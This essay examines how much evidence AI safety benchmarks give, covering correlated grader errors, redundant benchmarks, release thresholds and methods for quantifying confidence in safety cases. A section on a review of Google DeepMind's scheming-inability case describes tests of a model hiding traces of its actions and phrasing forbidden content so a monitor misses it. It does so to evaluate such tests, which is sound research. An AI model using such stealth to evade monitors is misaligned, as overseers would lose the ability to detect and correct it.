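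Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the test questions. One wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and if the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and all be marked wrong. Whatever the cause, a grader that shares the tested model's errors is likely to miss them.

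Kim and colleagues also tried using one model, the judge, to grade others by treating its answers as the answer key. Each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes correct whenever it had made the same ones. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. A safety grader usually has instructions about what counts as harmful, which may reduce the problem, but it can't apply them to harm it doesn't recognise.

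The resulting bias can be large. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests, and its grader catches 90% of other models' harmful answers but only 40% of this model's. The reported failure rate is then 0.4%. If the tester corrects for the 10% that the grader misses on other models, the estimate rises only to 0.44%. A larger test would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

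A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the grader misses more failures. If the grader catches 90% of harmful answers, a clean run of 520 requests is 110 times as likely from a model that never fails as from one that fails on 1 in 100 requests. If the grader catches 40%, the clean run is only 8 times as likely.

Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of model and grader against correct labels. For a safety test, people would have to read some of the answers that the grader passed, because the answers it flagged can't reveal a shared blind spot. This is slow, since 500 passed answers in the example would contain only about three undetected failures. A quicker check is to collect answers from the tested model that people have already judged harmful and see how many the grader flags.

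### Several benchmarks, one piece of evidence

A developer may report good results on five refusal benchmarks and present them as five reasons to believe the model is safe. The likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the results are independent among safe models and among unsafe ones. Otherwise, the second ratio has to compare how often safe and unsafe models pass the second test, counting only models that passed the first.

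Suppose 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass a refusal test, so a pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 4.75. Passing a second, independent test with the same pass rates would raise the combined factor to 22.6. But suppose the second test uses similar requests and the same grader, and that among models that passed the first test, 98% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones also pass the second. The second pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, for a combined factor of 5.8.

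Public benchmarks may well have correlated errors. Kaur describes AdvBench and HarmBench as partly redundant because both draw on a narrow range of hostile prompts. As a rough estimate from the formula for related items, averaging scores from five benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 gives about as much information as averaging 1.3 independent ones.

How much a second benchmark adds to the first depends on whether their errors are correlated, which is harder to measure than whether their scores are. Two benchmarks may rank models in the same order because both measure safety well, or because both give higher scores to models that avoid the same conspicuous words. The most useful second test is one that an unsafe model would probably fail even after passing the first. For example, if the first test is a list of single requests, the second could be a long conversation with an expert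 attacker.

### One model in many places

Correlated errors can also concentrate harm on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm uses a language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. With 20 firms whose rankings were unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm chose a language model at random, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not every rejection was necessarily an error. If all 20 firms used the same model and job description, they would interview the same people and reject the other 75% everywhere.

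Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI systems to check prescriptions, and each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a fault that makes it approve wrong doses for a day. If the systems fail independently, about one hospital a year has such a day, and its neighbours can help. If all the hospitals use the same model and the fault is in that model, nothing happens in most years, but about once in 1,000 years all 1,000 hospitals approve wrong doses on the same day. The average rate per hospital is the same in both cases, so a safety claim should state both the average and a limit on how many hospitals may fail at once.

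Deliberate attacks can also cause many services to fail together. When someone publishes a jailbreak for a popular model, every service that relies on the model and lacks its own safeguards may become vulnerable that day.

A good record is also much weaker evidence against shared faults than against separate ones. If 1,000 independent hospitals each go a year without a fault, the upper bound on the yearly risk at each is about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. For a fault that would affect all of them together, the same record amounts to one year of experience, so the bound is 95%. Installing each update at ten hospitals first would limit the damage from a fault that appears immediately, but not from one that only a rare input triggers.

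## Combining the evidence into one estimate

Each problem described so far weakens the evidence from a clean run, and a reviewer deciding on a release has to account for all of them together. Suppose a model has answered 520 harmful requests without giving a harmful answer. The reviewer wants to know whether it fails on 1 such request in 200, which she would accept, or on 1 in 100, which she would not, and she starts by considering the two rates equally likely.

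If the requests were independent and the test were sound, the clean run would multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by 13.7. But the requests consist of ten versions of each of 52 templates. With a correlation of 0.1 between versions of the same template, they provide about as much information as 274 independent requests. The probability of a clean run on 274 independent requests is 0.254 at the lower rate and 0.064 at the higher one, so the factor falls to 4.0.

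The reviewer also thinks there is a 10% chance that the test would have come out clean whatever the model was like. This changes the two probabilities to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.254 = 0.328 and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.064 = 0.158, and their ratio is 2.1.

| What the reviewer allows for | Factor | Confidence in the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | 50% |
| 520 independent requests, sound test | 13.7 | 93% |
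| Related requests | 4.0 | 80% |
| Related requests and 10% test doubt | 2.1 | 68% |

At 68% confidence, the failure rate she should expect is 1 in 151, compared with 1 in 133 before the test.

The discounts can't simply be multiplied. With a 10% chance that the test is broken, the factor would be only 1.6 if the requests were independent, so having related requests seems to help. This is because a clean run of related requests is less surprising, which gives less reason to suspect a broken test.

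Using an effective sample size in the formula is an approximation. Under the more exact beta-binomial model, the factor is 6.2 before accounting for doubt about the test and 2.0 after. The approximation is therefore poor for the intermediate figure but good for the final one, which corresponds to 67% confidence.

### Changing the inputs

The reviewer chose most of these inputs herself, so she should see how much each one affects the estimate. The next table shows the estimate when one input changes at a time, using the same approximation.

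| Change | Factor | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 68% |
| Independent requests | 1.6 | 61% |
| Correlation of 0.3 within templates | 1.7 | 63% |
| Test doubt of 1% | 3.6 | 78% |
| Test doubt of 30% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Twice as many templates | 1.5 | 60% |
| A safe model fails on 1 request in 1,000 | 5.0 | 83% |
| A safe model never fails | 6.3 | 86% |
| Initial confidence of 10% | 2.1 | 19% |
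| Initial confidence of 90% | 2.1 | 95% |

The estimate depends most on the reviewer's initial confidence, which the test can't supply, and next on the definition of a safe model. If a safe model would almost never fail, the reviewer should expect a clean run from it, and doubling the number of templates would raise the factor from 6.3 to 9.6. But if a safe model fails on 1 request in 200, doubling the number of templates lowers the factor to 1.5.

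### The assumption about real use

The 68% applies when requests are like those in the test and the model behaves as it did during the test. To make a claim about users, the reviewer has to state a further assumption herself.

Suppose she wants to claim that the model fails on at most 1 in 200 of the harmful requests that users send. She judges that this would be true of 80% of models with the lower failure rate on the test requests and 10% of those with the higher rate. Her confidence in the claim was therefore 45% before the test (half of 80% plus half of 10%). It rises to 57% after the test (0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 10%), which increases the odds by a factor of only 1.6.

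The clean run doesn't support either the 80% or the 10%. If the reviewer thought the two percentages were equal, because users' requests had nothing in common with the test's, the run wouldn't change her confidence in the claim about users. A limited release or a simulation based on real conversations could help her estimate the two percentages, but more test requests of the same kind could not.

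### The same test for a rarer harm

Suppose the unacceptable failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half that. With 520 independent requests and a sound test, a run with no failures multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1.0026. Allowing for related requests and 10% doubt about whether the test is sound reduces this factor to 1.0012, which raises the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 50.03%. Even with a sound test, independent requests and a safe model that never fails, the factor would be only 1.005.

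Doubt about whether the test is sound hardly matters here, because almost any model would pass, but it starts to matter when the test is large enough to be informative. With about 921,000 independent requests, passing a sound test without a failure would multiply the odds that the model is safe by 100. With a 10% chance that the test is unsound, the factor would be 1.09, or 10 if a safe model never fails. A developer who paid for that many requests without checking the judge would have wasted most of the money.

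For a harm this rare, the benchmark result barely changes the reviewer's confidence. She should therefore spend her time on the reasons for her initial confidence, such as the model's inability to do the harmful task or safeguards outside the model, rather than on the benchmark result.

### How much evidence a release needs

Whether 68% is enough depends on the costs of being wrong. Kaur compares the cost of releasing an unsafe model with the cost of delaying a safe one. If L is the first cost divided by the second, releasing has the lower expected cost when the odds that the model is safe are at least L. The test therefore has to multiply the odds by at least

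required factor = L/prior odds that the model is safe

Starting from even odds that the model is safe, a factor of 2.1 justifies a release only if a wrong release is at most 2.1 times as bad as a needless delay. Hardly anyone would set the ratio that low for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one. If the regulator starts at even odds, the evidence must multiply the odds that the system is safe by 100. With a sound test and failure rates of 1 in 100 for an unsafe system and 1 in 200 for a safe one, that takes 915 independent requests without a failure. A regulator who starts out 90% confident that the system is safe needs a factor of only 11, or 478 requests, while one who starts at 10% needs a factor of 900, or 1,351 requests.

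Doubt about the test can make the requirement impossible to meet. With 10% doubt, a clean run of any length can multiply the odds by at most 10. The regulator who began at 90% could reach odds of at most 90 to 1, short of the required 100 to 1, and the one who began at even odds could reach only 10 to 1. Both would have to check the test itself before running a longer one.

How much worse a wrong release would be than a delay is also a judgement, and the people making it may not bear the consequences of both. A delay costs the developer revenue, while a wrong release may mostly hurt others. The developer can limit the damage by releasing the model only to a few thousand monitored users, which may not require evidence as strong as a general release would.

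The same costs limit what further evidence is worth. Suppose the reviewer is 68% confident that the model is safe, but would delay the release without more evidence. Finding out for certain whether it is safe would have a 68% chance of sparing her a needless delay, so she should pay no more than 68% of the cost of that delay for any further test.

### Separating the evidence from the prior

A report that ends with "95% confident" doesn't reveal how much of that confidence came from the test. *Assurance 2.0*, a method for building and checking safety cases, therefore asks whether each piece of evidence is strong enough to rely on. One way to judge this is with a confirmation measure, which compares belief with and without the evidence or compares how well the claim and its negation predict it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe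 two of these measures, named after John Maynard Keynes and Ellery Eells. For a claim C and evidence E,

Keynes = log(P(C given E)/P(C))

Eells = P(C given E) − P(C)

A third, named after I. J. Good, is

Good = log(P(E given C)/P(E given not C))

With base-2 logarithms, Good's measure is the number of bits of evidence. For the clean run with a factor of 2.1, the three give:

| Initial confidence | Final confidence | Keynes | Eells | Good |
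|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 0.91 | 9 points | 1.06 |
| 50% | 68% | 0.43 | 18 points | 1.06 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.08 | 5 points | 1.06 |

Good's measure is the best of these for describing the test because it is the only one that is the same for all three reviewers. The other two describe the test's effect on a particular reviewer.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example where the final confidence is misleading. A program passes its tests, and the calculated probability that it is correct is 99.5%, but the inputs to the calculation already implied 98.5% before testing. A correct program would pass 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one 33% of the time, so passing multiplies the odds that the program is correct by only about 3.

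The weak point is the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is right. In their example, Bloomfield and Rushby add a check that the specification is clear enough to test against, which makes a good oracle more likely. An incorrect program then passes only 13% of the time, and the factor rises to 7.5. The test is now much more informative, but the final probability rises only from 99.5% to 99.85%. All the inputs are invented ("plucked from the air", as they put it), but a more informative test can also make little difference for any system that people already trust.

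Users of Assurance 2.0 accept a claim as true once the evidence for it is strong enough, then reason deductively from it. Barrett and colleagues point out that the method doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. The cost calculation above is one way to choose a threshold for the whole decision, but it doesn't determine how to divide that threshold among the parts of an argument.

### A safety case for cyber misuse

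Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They expanded AISI's template for inability arguments with hypothetical details. The part they chose claims that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It rests on three claims, to which they assigned probabilities for illustration:

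- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day (60%).
- The developer updates the safety case within five more days (90%).
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of learning that it is unsafe (80%).

Four more claims state the conditions under which the evidence and the reasoning hold, for example that a rehearsal of the shutdown was realistic. All seven claims must be true, and multiplying their probabilities gives a confidence of about 20%. A more cautious method adds up the probabilities that each claim is false, which is valid whether or not the claims are independent. Here they total more than 100%, so the minimum confidence this method can guarantee is zero.

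To be 95% confident that all seven parts hold, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident about a claim such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. These seven parts are also only one fragment of a much larger argument. Each condition an author adds lowers the result, so a more thorough argument gets a lower estimate.

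Barrett and colleagues tried getting the probabilities from a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 kinds of expert. Each copy gave a probability, received a summary of the others' answers and could revise its own, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions about public events, the panel was better calibrated than forecasters on the website Metaculus. The panel gave seven of eight objections to the cyber safety case a 62% to 73% chance of holding, and the eighth a 19% chance.

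Repeated runs of the panel gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues count this reproducibility as an advantage over human experts, but it is weak evidence that the answers are right, because 50 copies of one model can share the same mistake. Unlike the questions about public events, the objections to the safety case have no known outcomes to check the answers against.

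They concluded that confidence is hard to quantify, but that trying to do so can improve a safety case by showing where the doubts are. In this example, the claim about detecting new attacks is clearly the weakest of the three main ones, and a developer could see that without trusting the 20% figure.

### The review of Google DeepMind's argument

Barrett also led the external review of a published safety case, described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked either the stealth or the situational awareness needed for harmful scheming, citing the model's poor performance on tests of both.

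For each group of tests, the reviewers asked whether the tasks reflect the ability in question, whether the model really did badly on them, and whether the result carries over to deployment. They graded the answers on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. For both abilities, they gave a grade of moderate for the test tasks and weak for deployment. The estimate for 520 requests is also weaker for real use, with a factor of 1.6 compared with 2.1 for the test requests.

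Their reasons are more informative than the grades. Two of the stealth tasks provided most of the evidence. One requires the model to hide traces of its actions, and the other requires it to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor doesn't notice. A model with excellent stealth should do better on these than Gemini did. Failure at a longer task about strategic rule-breaking was less informative, since a stealthy model could also fail it through poor planning. If a stealthy model would fail 70% of the time and a model without stealth would always fail, one failure multiplies the odds that the model lacks stealth by only 1.4.

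Nine of the 11 situational awareness tasks require the model to realise that it can't finish unless it changes a configuration file. Because these tasks are so similar, the reviewers declined to count them as separate evidence. If their outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the nine would provide about as much information as two independent tasks. The tests also mostly used single sessions, so they would miss awareness that builds up through memory across sessions.

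Two members of the team did this weighing. They found the process valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they didn't find the outputs directly useful. The review recommends trying it if time permits. The exercise also showed which tests to improve, whereas a single overall grade would have hidden the difference between the informative tasks and the others.

### How the parts of an argument combine

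The low figure for the cyber safety case raised the question of whether multiplication was the right rule. Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed both of the rules that Barrett and colleagues used, and no longer recommend either for general use. The right calculation depends on why an argument has several parts. Their example has three supporting claims, with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the three claims relate | Combined confidence |
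|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they depend on one another | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
| All must be true, and each success makes the next more likely | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but they remove the same doubts | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their doubts are independent | 99.7% |

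The third row uses 89% and 95% for the second and third claims, given that the earlier ones are true. The other inputs are the same in every row, but the remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%. A reviewer who argues over whether one claim deserves 85% or 90% may miss the more important question of how the claims fit together.

For the cyber safety case, Bloomfield and Rushby concluded that multiplying the probabilities was correct after all. Detection, revision and shutdown must happen in sequence, and each stated probability already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Their result, 22%, is slightly higher than the product of all seven parts because it leaves one out.

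The bottom row of the table shows the appeal of a two-legged argument, which supports one claim in two different ways. Littlewood and Wright compare it to a safety system with two different channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Such a system should be more reliable than a single channel, and two arguments should likewise justify more confidence than one, although arguments, like channels, can share a flaw.

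In the running estimate, a second clean run of the same size, using new templates, raises the reviewer's confidence only if a different judge scores it. Suppose that judge is built separately and has its own independent 10% chance of being broken. Each run then multiplies the odds by about 2.1, the two together multiply them by about 4.3, and her confidence rises from 68% to 81%. If the same judge scores both runs, the combined factor is only 1.5 and her confidence falls to 60%, because two clean runs make her suspect the judge. Littlewood and Wright similarly found that a second supportive argument can lower confidence.

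Some reviewers grade each part of the evidence instead of using probabilities. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a weakest-link rule for tests in controlled environments. It defines 15 dimensions of evidence, and a deployment claim can be no stronger than the weakest dimension it depends on. In one example, a robot controller passes a large set of simulated tests, then makes unsafe contact on a real robot because the simulated gripper was too forgiving. More simulated successes would not have raised the grade for a claim about real contact.

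Under the weakest-link rule, a strong result in one area can't make up for missing evidence in another, as it could in an average. In the case of the 520 requests, the claim about real users would remain unsupported, whatever the score, until someone tested whether the result carries over to them. But the rule ignores how small doubts add up. If an argument needs seven independent claims and each is 90% likely to be true, the rule gives 90%, but the chance that all seven are true is only 48%. The weakest link is therefore best treated as an upper limit on confidence in the whole argument.

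### When the evidence can't settle the decision

Before calculating anything, a reviewer can check whether the benchmark evidence is enough to determine the decision. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) gives an exact test. The reviewer groups all candidates that have identical benchmark evidence. The evidence determines the decision only if, within each group, the right action is the same for every candidate. If a group contains both a candidate that should be accepted and one that should be rejected, no further analysis of the same scores can distinguish them.

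Two language models could both refuse all 520 requests in a benchmark, while only one of them also refuses the same requests written in verse. A developer whose users write verse should release only that one. But the models' benchmark results are identical, so an average, a confidence interval or a new ranking calculated from them would be the same for both.

Mansouri and Arai applied the test mainly to chemistry and materials. In Tox21, a public collection of toxicity data, they grouped compounds by their results in seven laboratory tests and checked whether those results determined the result of an eighth. In 97.9% of the groups they did not, but a single exception was enough to make a group mixed. Predicting the majority result in each group was wrong for only 1.19% of compounds. In JARVIS, a materials collection, the benchmark predicted one property and the decision depended on another,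 and the same approach was wrong 20.3% of the time.

Better accuracy on the benchmark doesn't remove this limit. In a simulated example, Mansouri and Arai assumed perfect knowledge of the property that the benchmark measured. When the decision depended strongly on something else, that knowledge was enough to settle the decision for only 45.4% of candidates.

They then allowed the decision-maker to measure the missing property whenever the evidence was ambiguous. This reduced wrong decisions to 0.027% of compounds in Tox21 and 0.128% of materials in JARVIS, mainly because the procedure measured more than 97% of candidates in both datasets. The break-even point for measuring is a more useful result. In JARVIS, every 98 measurements avoid about 20 wrong decisions, so measuring is worthwhile if the burden of one measurement is less than about 21% of the harm from one wrong decision. In Tox21,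 where the benchmark was already a good guide, the limit is about 1.2%.

Almost any safety benchmark would fail the strict version of this test, since some pair of models with equal scores will differ in use. A benchmark that fails can still be useful, as the majority rule in Tox21 shows. Safety reviewers can best use the test to find a pair of models that the current evidence can't distinguish, then choose the next evaluation to tell them apart.

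### The dispute over numbers

Many safety specialists distrust this kind of calculation. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. The most detailed criticism is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), in which the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. The inventors usually supported each method with one worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed the examples slightly and got implausible answers from nine of the 12.

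One argument that a system was safe depended on having a complete list of hazards. Reducing confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered the calculated confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Another method averaged the confidence in two claims, 95% and 50%, to get 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95%, raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

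They also objected that analysts must choose weights, probabilities and combination rules without strict guidelines. A precise result can then make people trust a guess. They concluded that the methods need further validation, through controlled experiments or historical studies, before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system may enter service.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these examples. It requires reviewers to check the logic and resolve serious objections first, so an argument with 0.01% confidence in its list of hazards would never reach the calculation. In the less extreme example, with 85% confidence in the list, their rule gives 76.5%, which is at least more plausible than the original method's 89.5%.

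This answers the examples but not the demand for validation, because Bloomfield and Rushby also rely on worked examples. In one of theirs, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and a separate analysis of the program gives 90%. If the doubts about each are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. But with only 90% confidence that the two methods are different enough, their rule multiplies 99.5% by 90% and returns 89.5%, less than testing alone. The rule gives the argument no credit if the methods overlap, even though testing would still justify 95%. Including that credit raises the result to about 99%.

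Avoiding numbers has its own risks. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, when officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. But they also mention the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather. They recommend calculation only to supplement logical checks and open challenge, mainly to compare arguments and find weak parts.

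The stronger reply to Graydon and Holloway is that a decision made without numbers still implicitly weighs the evidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that it is rarely possible to be certain of a claim about safety or reliability. Anyone who approves a release has therefore accepted some chance of being wrong. Suppose a developer begins at even odds, considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a delay, and releases the model after the clean run. By the same arithmetic, the developer must have treated the run as multiplying the odds by at least 100, which requires a test doubt of no more than 1%. That judgement is as subjective as the reviewer's 10%, and nobody can challenge it until someone writes it down.

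The reviewer doesn't need exact inputs to use the estimate. Across the changes in the table, the final odds never exceed about 19 to 1. If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a delay, she should not approve the model on this evidence, whichever row she prefers. If it is only twice as bad, release is justified in some rows but not in others. Checking whether the judge works could help her decide in that case, but more precise calculation would not.
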